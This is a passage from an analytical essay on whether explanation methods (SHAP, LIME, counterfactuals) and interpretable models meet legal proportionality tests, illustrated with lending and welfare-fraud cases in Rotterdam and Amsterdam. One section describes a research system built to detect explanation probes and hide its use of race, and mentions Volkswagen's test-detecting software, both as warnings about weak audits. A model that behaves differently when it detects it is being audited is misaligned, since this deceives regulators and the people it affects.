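These scores are less reliable than they look. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the comparison, and that SHAP's scores of 5 apply only when software calculates its values exactly, which many common versions do not. They also combined the scores into an index of how well each method fits particular articles of the AI Act. For the individual explanations in Article 86, SHAP ranks highest with 0.80 out of 1, followed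 by Anchors with 0.68. Applying the same formula to LIME's scores gives 0.40.

The index can be reconciled with the findings of Bordt and colleagues. SHAP's stability score assumes a fixed model and input. The invented lender would get the same SHAP values each time it used the same baseline, but that doesn't help an applicant who had no say in choosing the baseline. The index can reasonably guide which tool an engineer tries first, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can use the result. Much of the research in this area seems to have a similar problem. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so.

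### Letting a person contest a decision

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the CJEU treats contesting the decision as the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation. This is also the purpose for which the technical evidence is most discouraging. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that LIME, Anchors and counterfactuals cannot show that a particular decision was wrong, even to a reader with perfectly sound intuitions about what should matter.

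A counterfactual illustrates their argument. Suppose the benefits authority tells a claimant that the model would not have flagged her if her bank balance had been €10 lower. She reasonably replies that €10 can't be the difference between an honest person and a fraudster, so the model should treat both files alike. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of the two files, but it may be the other one, and perhaps the model should have flagged both. The counterfactual therefore doesn't prove an error in her case. Similarly, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. That is odd, and it may show that the model's estimates are off for some similar applicants, but the refusal can still be correct. Since most models make some errors, this kind of evidence gives a decision-maker little reason to reverse a decision.

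Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that do give a reason. The simplest is an incorrect input. If the file lists two addresses because an office never cancelled the claimant's old registration, and the model no longer flags her once someone corrects the mistake, the authority can hardly defend the flag without casting doubt on its own model. She may also have information that wasn't among the model's inputs, for example that the sudden rise in her bank balance was compensation for an accident.

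The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the provider trains 100 models in the same way, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point, and 70 of them flag the claimant while 30 don't. Whether or not her data justify a flag, at least 30 models misjudged her, so a model drawn at random had at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This holds only if her data are accurate and the provider has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. It also requires somebody to train the other models.

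A claimant needs to know which kind of error she is trying to prove. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish a decision that gets the facts wrong from one that gets the available data wrong. In the benefits example, most of the people the model flags were correctly paid, and the authority accepted that risk when it decided to investigate so many. A claimant who shows that models disagree about her has shown only that her data may not justify a flag. For most people it will be more useful to find a wrong input or supply a missing fact.

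SHAP and LIME contribute little to either, except by drawing attention to an input that the claimant can then check. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations can't support real contestation at all, because a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. This is a fair description of LIME, but it seems too strong for a counterfactual that somebody has verified by running the model, since that is a true statement about what the model would have done.

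The bigger problem with counterfactuals is that the deployer selects them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and suggest letting people test a limited number of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise recommend letting people query the model with alternative inputs and telling them what information it used. The claimant could then enter her single address and see whether the flag disappears. The authority wouldn't have to disclose the model, but people might use the queries to learn how to avoid detection.

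### Whether justification would work better

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski 2026) objects to the whole approach, because engineers developed these tools to improve their models and rejected borrowers can't use the output. In earlier experiments, Górski and colleagues showed lawyers passages of text with the influential words highlighted. The lawyers, who were used to facts and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of these explanations. In Górski's view, a bank that gives a consumer a list of weights complies with the letter of the law without helping anyone. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" and adds that disclosing the full source code wouldn't help the consumer either.

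The alternative is to justify a decision as a court would. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at a conclusion from how they defend it, and Górski points out that the law is mostly concerned with the defence. Judges aren't expected to report which neurons fired while they considered a case. But a judge who relies on an expert can't justify the judgment merely by saying that the expert decided it, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that buys a credit score. The bank should set out the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

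Górski finds support for this in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires the lender to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. The wording is compatible with Górski's reading but doesn't clearly require a legal argument. Górski would keep technical explanations, which engineers still need, and reads the right to explanation broadly enough to include both technical and legal ones. Górski objects to giving consumers only the raw technical output.

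The comparison to judges has a serious problem. A judge's published reasons matter because a higher court can overturn the judgment if the reasons are bad. A lender's model produces its result before anyone writes the justification, and the lender can write one that has little to do with that result. The invented lender could send the 25-year-old a clear letter about her low income and its duty to lend responsibly. Every sentence might be true, yet the letter might never mention her short job history, which lost her the most points when she was compared with applicants of all ages. The letter would be much easier to read than a SHAP chart but much less useful to someone who suspects age discrimination.

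Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications from the case file and the technical explanation, but acknowledges that they sometimes invent facts. Lenders can already produce persuasive text, but the borrower has no assurance that the reasons in the letter determined the outcome. A justification would be more useful if the lender had to reconsider the refusal whenever the stated reasons turned out to be wrong.

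The proposals for letting people query a model suggest another reply to Górski. A partial explanation can support a challenge even if the person understands almost nothing about the model. The claimant with the outdated address needs to know that the file contains two addresses and that the flag depends on the second, but she doesn't need a legal argument from the authority or an account of the model's logic. Górski accepts something similar elsewhere in the paper, noting that someone who learns a model penalises age can use this in later legal proceedings.

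A measure passes the suitability step if it contributes to its aim to at least a minimum degree. If the aim is to let people contest a decision, a list of the inputs together with a chance to test corrections probably meets that standard. A single counterfactual meets it if the error is in the input it mentions. LIME coefficients that might change on the next run probably don't meet it on their own.

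### Helping officials catch errors

An official who reviews the model's flags before an investigation starts works for the authority, which presumably wants her to find mistakes, so manipulation is less of a concern. The question is whether explanations make people better at noticing that a model is wrong, which experiments can test fairly directly.

The results are discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some participants could see how the model worked, and others saw only its predictions. Seeing how it worked helped participants guess what it would predict when it had few inputs. But participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because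 they had too much information to take in.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. This effect would be particularly bad in the benefits example, because an official who becomes more willing to trust every flag will let more of the many mistaken ones through.

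SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which participants caught 16.2% of a system's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation written by a language model, and 37.5% when it gave only the estimated probability that its answer was right. The first version of the paper called this a "persuasion paradox". A revised version in August 2026 reported that differences in error-catching among the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and concluded that no kind of support works best for every task. The gap may well be real, but a court shouldn't treat the figures as settled, and they may not apply to SHAP charts.

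SmarterArticles sensibly concludes that explanations help when the reader can check them. An official can check whether a claimant really has two addresses, but learning that the second address contributed 0.31 to a risk score gives her little she can use, though it may reassure her that the computer had a reason.

An authority that relies on explanations for this aim should therefore have to produce its own evidence that they work, which wouldn't be hard to collect. It could take several hundred old cases in which investigators have established the truth, show half of its officials the flag and the model's explanation and the other half only the flag, and compare how many mistaken flags each group catches. If the explanations don't help officials catch more mistaken flags, they are not a suitable safeguard, however faithful they are to the model.

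### Detecting discrimination

Finding that a model gives weight to nationality or age is relevant to a discrimination claim, but finding that it gives them no weight is much less informative, because other inputs can act as proxies. In the lending example, SHAP would never list age as a reason for the refusal, since age isn't an input. Someone has to notice that job history disadvantages young applicants, and the lender's choice of baseline can make this harder to see.

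Developers can also deliberately conceal how a system decides. LIME and common versions of SHAP query a model with altered files, many of which describe combinations of characteristics that no real person has. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built a system that used race to decide about real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected such a file, so the explanations mostly pointed to the harmless rule. This also suggests caution about the 4 out of 5 that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP for resisting manipulation, which probably means that SHAP is harder to fool than LIME.

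No court is known to have found a deployer doing this, and an examiner who could read the code would have a good chance of discovering it. But Popoola and Sheppard argue that the weakness exists even without deliberate fraud, because post-hoc methods by their structure cannot certify that a model applies the same criteria to different groups. This is partly because whether it does so depends on assumptions about what causes what, which data about past decisions can't supply.

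The obvious alternative is behavioural testing. An examiner can compare how often the lender refuses younger and older applicants, or how often the authority's model wrongly flags people of different nationalities. She can also change one input at a time and see how the output changes. For most discrimination claims, this will be better evidence than SHAP values.

Testing outcomes can miss differences in how a model treats people. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for the group they belong to, and who both get their loans. According to the explanations, the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Comparing approval rates would show no disparity. Feature attribution could alert an examiner to the difference, but she would then have to check that the model, and not the explanation method, had produced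 it.

Post-hoc methods are therefore suitable for detecting discrimination only in the limited sense that they can suggest where to look, especially if the examiner chooses the files and the baseline herself. A deployer's own SHAP values are weak evidence that its model doesn't discriminate.

### Letting a court review the system

A court that reviews the system as a whole has more general questions, such as how reliable the model is, on what grounds it selects people and whether those grounds are relevant. Explanations of single decisions are a poor starting point for answering them. Huang and Grote observe that people usually establish a model's reliability from its track record, which doesn't require understanding how it works. They add that assessing reliability is a job for experts, and that developers and the institutions that use the model have to show that it is reliable. An individual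 who contests a decision, by contrast, has to find the error herself.

The court still needs to know the grounds of selection, and it might try to infer them from many individual explanations. But Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for reasonably complex models, using SHAP and similar methods to infer how the model would respond to a changed input may work no better than guessing. They found that running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better, which is close to what Bordt and colleagues recommend to examiners.

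The deployer might instead give the court a simplified description of the entire model. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Intuitively, if a short description reproduced every output, the model would not be so complicated. An explanation that covers only a small region, such as applicants similar to one person, can be much simpler and still be accurate there. Rao also argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once.

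This limit applies to perfect explanations, which the suitability step doesn't require. A summary that is wrong about one file in a million would be adequate for most courts. The important factors are how often the summary differs from the model and whether its errors fall on a particular group of people. The deployer can measure both by running the summary and the model on the same files. Without this comparison, judges can't tell whether a simplified description matches the real system.

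Some explanations are designed only to be plausible. Metikoš and van Domselaar, writing about AI tools that assist judges, argue that whether this is acceptable depends on why the law allows people to contest decisions. If the purpose is to correct errors, a plausible explanation that doesn't match the system could be worse than none, because people would look for the error in the wrong place. Similarly, a court reviewing the benefits authority's model has to decide whether the model's actual grounds for picking 5,000 people were good enough, so a convincing account of grounds it might have used doesn't help.

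A deployer can strengthen its case by letting an independent expert query the model and inspect the code and training data. Bordt and colleagues think that even then, no examiner could judge some choices right or wrong, such as which of several equally accurate models to use. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave deployers any such discretion would have to require interpretable models for these decisions.

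## Whether a simpler model or a milder form of evidence would do (necessity)

A deployer can avoid most of the problems with post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read directly. A court would consider that option at the necessity step. In a review of the system, claimants can argue that an interpretable model would find wrongly paid claims just as well as the opaque one. If they are right, the opaque model fails the necessity test. In a review of the explanation duty, the company will argue that the court or regulator could learn just as much from less intrusive evidence.

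### The argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against opaque models. She calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns such as age, income or number of addresses, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

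One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. This is impressive, though it may show that COMPAS is weak as much as that simple models are strong. The rules also use age and sex explicitly, which would cause separate legal problems. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin thinks that people could read it if the company published it, so the milder measure here might simply be disclosure.

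In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the same data.

Readable models can also improve over time. Rudin's team spent years predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting those errors.

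Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Organisations would have to make sure no such model exists before selling a black box. This is very close to the necessity step, with the burden of proof on the provider. A weaker version would let organisations use black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Both are policy proposals, and no court is known to have adopted either.

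### Why an equally good simple model might exist

Rudin's theoretical argument is that most datasets allow many good models, so some of them are likely to be simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

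$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f)\le \hat{L}(\hat{f})+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, $\hat{L}(f)$ is the error of model *f* on the training data, and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error. The set contains every model whose error is within θ of the lowest. If the lowest error is 10% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 11%.

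The necessity question fits this definition well. A court would have to choose θ by deciding how much loss of performance to ignore, and then ask whether the set contains an interpretable model. It should measure error on new cases, because a model can fit its training data well and still predict badly.

Noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the right answer is fixed, from problems such as predicting crime, where two people with identical files can behave differently. When outcomes are noisy in this way, a complex model has little extra signal to find and is more likely to learn chance patterns in the data. Welfare fraud is surely noisy in this sense. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision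 and language, so the argument is much less useful to someone challenging a language model that reads case files.

A deployer can check cheaply whether the set is likely to be large. The rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) is to train several very different kinds of model, such as neural networks, boosted decision trees and logistic regression. If they perform similarly, an equally accurate simple model is more likely to exist. That is still only a reason to look for one. Finding the best small model can be a very hard computation, and somebody has to decide what simplicity is worth. The algorithm behind the three-rule model, for example, minimises

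$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model, and a court might well treat that choice as part of the balancing step.

### How interpretable models compare with opaque ones

The strongest interpretable competitor in recent tests is usually the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. Most versions also include some pairs of inputs:

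$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Anyone can plot each $f_j$ as a curve showing, for example, how the score changes as a bank balance rises. The invented lender's formula, 10 × income + 2 × income × years, has this form, with one term for income and one for income and years together. Because the score is the sum of these terms, the deployer can tell a person exactly how much each contributed.

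*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared an EBM with LightGBM and XGBoost, two standard opaque methods that combine many decision trees. RuleFit, a more compact method, produces a list of weighted rules. The table gives averages over 24 real-world datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a wrongly paid claim, above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the number of pieces a reviewer would have to inspect to go through the whole model.

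| Model | AUC | Pieces to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |

The EBM is practically as accurate as the opaque models, but no claimant will read its 2,278 table entries. It is interpretable in the sense that each score breaks down exactly into contributions and each curve is easy to plot. A model that a person could read in an afternoon loses almost one point of AUC, so there is a small trade-off between accuracy and readability.

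Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans had had a heart attack. In the main comparison, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an interpretable model, nearly matched the best model, with an AUC of 0.843 compared with 0.844. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) likewise reports that a neural network designed to show the separate effect of each input performed about as well as its opaque counterpart.

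The results don't all point this way. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable additive model only 0.900. A more serious challenge comes from tabular foundation models. These are neural networks that have learned from huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial ones, and can predict outcomes in a new table after reading some labelled examples. TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks models by Elo rating, the system chess players use. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the difference between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the ratings of October 2026:

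| Model | Elo | Rank out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,411 | 25 |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,254 | 58 |

At these ratings, the EBM should lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. Elo doesn't measure the size of these gaps. On the same leaderboard, the best method on each dataset has an error on average 21% lower than the EBM's, 17% lower than LightGBM's and 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. If the EBM's AUC were 0.90, an error 21% lower would mean an AUC of about 0.92.

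The heart study included two foundation models, TabPFN v2 and TabICL, and the EBM performed about as well as both. But their standard versions rate 1,246 and 1,303 on TabArena, close to the EBM, so the study is weak evidence about how the EBM compares with the current leaders. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks hadn't made noticeable progress on noisy problems. That now looks too strong as a general statement about tabular data, but it may still be true of the noisiest problems, which could include fraud prediction.

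A court, however, would consider the opaque model that the deployer actually uses. If the benefits authority runs something like LightGBM, as many organisations do, it can't defend that choice by pointing to the accuracy of Kumo-Tabular. An authority that did use a leading foundation model would have a better defence. The strength of a defence based on accuracy can also change quickly. LightGBM was third in the leaderboard that *TabArena* (2025) published in June 2025 and 25th sixteen months later.

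### Whether fifty claims make a difference

Suppose the benefits authority's provider trains an interpretable model on the same data, and both models flag 5,000 of the 100,000 claims. As before, 2,000 claims are wrongly paid.

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid claims found | 1,500 | 1,450 |
| Wrongly paid claims missed | 500 | 550 |
| Correctly paid people under investigation | 3,500 | 3,550 |

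The interpretable model finds 97% as many wrongly paid claims. Whether that is "equally effective" depends on the court. In its 2021 ruling on pandemic restrictions, Germany's Constitutional Court held that a milder measure must be clearly equivalent in every respect. A shortfall of 50 claims would probably be enough for the opaque model to pass that test, although the Court was reviewing a legislature, which gets more leeway than an authority buying software. The CJEU asked in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) whether a company could "reasonably" achieve its interest just as effectively by less restrictive means, which leaves room to ignore a small shortfall. Canada's Supreme Court is more generous to claimants. In *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren* (2009), a case about compulsory photographs on driving licences, it said an alternative counts if it achieves the government's objective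 "in a real and substantial manner", which the interpretable model very likely does.

The authority could instead use the interpretable model and investigate more people until it finds all 1,500 wrongly paid claims. If one in ten of the next claims on the model's list is wrongly paid, finding the missing 50 means investigating another 500 people, 450 of whom were paid correctly. The interpretable model would then find as many wrongly paid claims as the opaque one, but with 4,000 needless investigations instead of 3,500.

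That complicates the other half of the necessity test, which requires the alternative to be milder. Everyone the interpretable model flags can learn why, which makes it easier to object. But even when both models flag the same number of people, the interpretable model subjects 50 more people to an investigation they did nothing to deserve. A court that cares most about the investigations themselves might conclude that the interpretable model is harsher. If it does, or if it thinks the 50 missed claims matter, the opaque model passes the necessity step, and the court considers the alternative's readability at the balancing step instead.

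The gap of 50 might also be due to chance. Suppose both models find 1,250 of the wrongly paid claims, the opaque model alone finds another 250, and the interpretable model alone finds another 200. If the two models were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about √(250 + 200), or 21 claims, so a gap of 50 is probably real. If the opaque model alone found 550 and the interpretable model alone found 500, the typical gap would be about 32, and a gap of 50 would be weak evidence that the opaque model is better.

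To collect these figures, the authority should run both models on claims picked at random and then checked by investigators, because its old files mostly show outcomes for people officials chose to investigate.

The burden of proof can decide the case if the sample is small. A comparison that finds no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equal, since the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore decided in advance that a shortfall of less than 0.005 in AUC would not matter, then tested whether the EBM stayed within that margin, which it did against all nine rivals. A margin chosen in advance is also more credible than one a party picks after seeing the results. Claimants who had to prove equivalence would need a result like the EBM's. If the burden were on the authority, it would have to show that the interpretable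 model falls short by more than the margin. With a sample of a few hundred, neither side may be able to prove its point, and the side with the burden would then lose.

It is reasonable to put this burden on the authority, because claimants can point to the EBM as a plausible alternative but don't have the data to train one. The authority would need little computing time. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, choosing the settings for an EBM took 21 seconds on average. Preparing the data and consulting people who know the benefits system would take much longer, as Rudin acknowledges, but the authority should already have done most of that work for the opaque model. An authority that never tried an interpretable model therefore has a weak excuse for not knowing how well one would perform.

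### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, a 2023 *WIRED* investigation, the model was a gradient boosting machine, the same family as LightGBM and XGBoost, with 315 inputs that included age, sex and command of Dutch. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. The journalists later obtained the model and changed one characteristic at a time in test profiles. They found, for example, that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's risk score.

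Amsterdam wanted to avoid a repeat. Its model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. It screened new welfare applications and marked some for investigation. Flagged applications weren't automatically rejected, but investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, on the blog The Digital Speaker, reports that the model used 15 inputs, none of them sensitive characteristics. The city promised in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model would show which data had led to a flag.

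Even so, tests before the pilot showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The city adjusted the training data, but in the pilot, which began in April 2023, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported reporting on the project, says the remaining biases led the city to scrap it. The model had also failed to improve on the caseworkers who normally screen applications.

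The two cities are not a controlled experiment, because Rotterdam scored people who already received welfare, Amsterdam scored applicants, and the models had different inputs. A necessity review would require training an EBM on Rotterdam's data, which nobody is known to have done. Such a model would probably have performed about as well as Rotterdam's, because EBMs roughly match models of that type in the benchmarks.

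Interpretability let Amsterdam publish a short, complete list of inputs and let caseworkers see exactly what had produced a flag, which Rotterdam's model did not allow. But it didn't make Amsterdam's model fair or accurate, and in both cities people discovered the bias by examining outputs. A readable curve for "number of addresses" doesn't show that the people with several addresses are mostly of one nationality.

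The heart study shows the same limits with better data. At a single threshold, its EBM detected 75% of heart attacks among women and 89% among men, and XGBoost had almost exactly the same gap. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about four percentage points, since other inputs partly stood in for it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got the gap down to about one point by editing the EBM's curves and adjusting the scores for each sex. However, setting separate thresholds for women and men worked just as well, and did so for XGBoost too. Being able to read the model helped them see where the disparity came from, but they didn't need it to remove the disparity. (Separate thresholds for men and women might themselves be unlawful in a benefits system.)

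Their results also suggest that claimants should look at the inputs as well as the type of model. Removing two inputs that were consequences of heart disease, such as a previous diagnosis of a related condition, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap that remained between the best and worst models. Cutting the remaining 37 inputs to 15 that people could report themselves lowered AUC by only 0.02. Even if its model were interpretable, a city that uses 315 inputs could therefore face the necessity argument that a model with a small fraction of them would find nearly as many wrongly paid claims and intrude much less on private life.

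Using no model is another alternative. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had informally advised Amsterdam for almost two years, was astonished to hear of the plan to score every applicant. In an English version that the Pulitzer Center republished, he describes "unfixable problems" in using the algorithm on real people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw a chance to make the system more efficient and remove bias. A court could most obviously settle their disagreement by comparing Smart Check with the caseworkers, and on the pilot's results Smart Check would have had difficulty passing that test.

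The aim determines what counts as success in that comparison. The newspaper *Trouw*, in an account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, reports that Amsterdam wanted to protect vulnerable citizens and was not trying to catch as many fraudsters as possible. A city with that aim can't easily defend an opaque model by saying it finds 50 more wrongly paid claims, but it could point to the 50 fewer people investigated needlessly.

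### Choosing among kinds of evidence

When a company challenges a duty to explain its model, the court compares kinds of evidence instead of kinds of model. Mougan and colleagues have the most developed method for comparing evidence, but they designed it for risk tests, so applying it to interpretability evidence is an inference.

They picture each possible test as a point on a graph, with its burden on one axis and its effectiveness (how much it reveals about the risk) on the other. Suitability sets a minimum level of effectiveness. The tests above that minimum that pass the necessity step form a line, the frontier, along which more effective tests are always more burdensome. Balancing means choosing a point on that line.

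One example is the risk that a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest of three tests, HonestCyberEval, points the model to code that contains planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is probably harmless in this respect, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench resembles the work of real security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Each test can provide some level of information that neither of the others provides more cheaply, so all three are on the frontier of cost and information.

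Necessity therefore rules out wasteful tests but doesn't determine which of the others to use, and the same probably applies to interpretability evidence. A court that wants to know whether the benefits model indirectly selects people by nationality could ask for any of the following.

| Evidence | What the provider gives up | What the court learns |
|---|---|---|
| Existing documentation | Very little | The inputs and the provider's own tests |
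| Error rates on past claims | Some time and access | Whether wrongful flags fall more on some nationalities |
| An expert's queries | Supervised use of the model | Which inputs change the result |
| Confidential inspection | Its secrets, to one expert | Possibly how the disparity arose |
| Publication of the model | Its secrets, to everyone | Little that the expert could not report |

Documentation alone probably falls below the minimum. Publication is unnecessary because confidential inspection would give the court about as much information and burden the provider less. For each of the three options in between, there seems to be no less burdensome option that would inform the court as well. This ranking assumes that the purpose is to inform the court. If the legislature wanted claimants or the public to be able to examine the model, confidential inspection would not be as effective as publication,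 and the provider could not successfully argue that publication is unnecessary on that ground.

Mougan and colleagues say an informative test should be realistic, sensitive to real differences, specific to the risk, and rigorous. These criteria also work quite well for explanations. For example, the SHAP charts that looked much the same for a good cancer classifier and for one trained on random labels were not sensitive, and a chart for a single claimant is not specific enough to show discrimination against a group.

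They acknowledge a weakness in the method. Information has several dimensions, so one test may be more realistic and another more rigorous, and no formula can determine which reveals more overall. They would treat two tests as equally effective if their remaining differences are negligible for the risk in question, and they accept that deciding this takes a normative judgment. A court has to make the same judgment about the 50 missed claims.

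### Source code as a last resort

The AI Act already applies this kind of reasoning to one demand for evidence. Under Article 74(13), the national authorities that enforce the Act can obtain the source code of a high-risk system only on a reasoned request and if two conditions hold. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have "been exhausted or proved insufficient". The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained only the first condition, so the legislature added the requirement to try milder methods first. Article 74(12) is less strict about documentation and training data, giving the authorities full access as far as their tasks require it.

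The rule protects providers against regulators. It neither gives claimants a right to see anything nor limits what a court may order under other laws. It will have little practical use until the postponed requirements for high-risk systems apply.

A drawback of the fixed order is that regulators may not realise their tests are insufficient, especially if a provider has designed its system to do well on them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised test conditions. Researchers without access to the code first noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. This suggests that regulators should try more realistic tests before they conclude that they need the code, but also that passing the standard tests shouldn't end the inquiry. Mougan and colleagues recommend a similar progression from less demanding tests to more demanding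 ones, but would let regulators ask for the more demanding ones sooner when there are signs of higher risk.

It is also unclear whether "source code" includes a model's weights. The code that runs a trained neural network may be short and fairly standard, while nearly everything that distinguishes the network from other models is in its weights. If the term excludes weights, Article 74(13) restricts access to the less informative part and leaves open on what terms a regulator can get the weights. The problem hardly arises with an EBM, because a plot of its curves shows what the model has learned.

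A provider may object that analysing an opaque model's weights would be slow, expensive and intrusive. Mougan and colleagues would take into account how far the provider created these constraints itself. If it could have built an interpretable model that performed about as well, it chose the design that made the explanation expensive, and a court could reasonably give that expense less weight.

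## How certain the evidence must be when the interference is serious

An opaque model that finds 50 more wrongly paid claims than the best interpretable one may pass the necessity step, but the court still has to decide whether the gain justifies the harm. Doubts about the evidence matter a great deal here, because a benefit that may not exist can't justify much harm. Robert Alexy has given the best-known account of how to weigh those doubts.

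### Two laws and a formula

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) bases balancing on two laws. The first is that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. The second is that the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain the premises underlying it must be.

To apply the first law, judges rate each side as light, moderate or serious. One of Alexy's examples is a 1992 ruling about the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court rated the order as a serious interference with freedom of expression. "Born Murderer" was part of a running joke about many people's names, so protecting the officer from it was at most moderately important,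 and damages for it were disproportionate. Being called a "cripple" seriously humiliated him, so the two sides had equal weight and the Court upheld the damages for that insult.

Alexy's weight formula expresses this reasoning in numbers and adds the reliability of the evidence:

$$W = \frac{I_1 \times W_1 \times R_1}{I_2 \times W_2 \times R_2}$$

- *I₁* is the intensity of the interference with the right. *I₂* is the importance of the aim, measured by how much the aim would suffer if the state did not interfere. Both can be 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious).
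- *W₁* and *W₂* are the abstract weights of the right and the aim, meaning their importance apart from the case, on the same scale. The right to life, for example, weighs more than the general freedom to act as one likes. Equal abstract weights cancel out.
- *R₁* and *R₂* are the reliability of the premises about how the measure affects the right and the aim. Reliable premises count as 1, plausible ones as 1/2, and premises that are merely not evidently false as 1/4.

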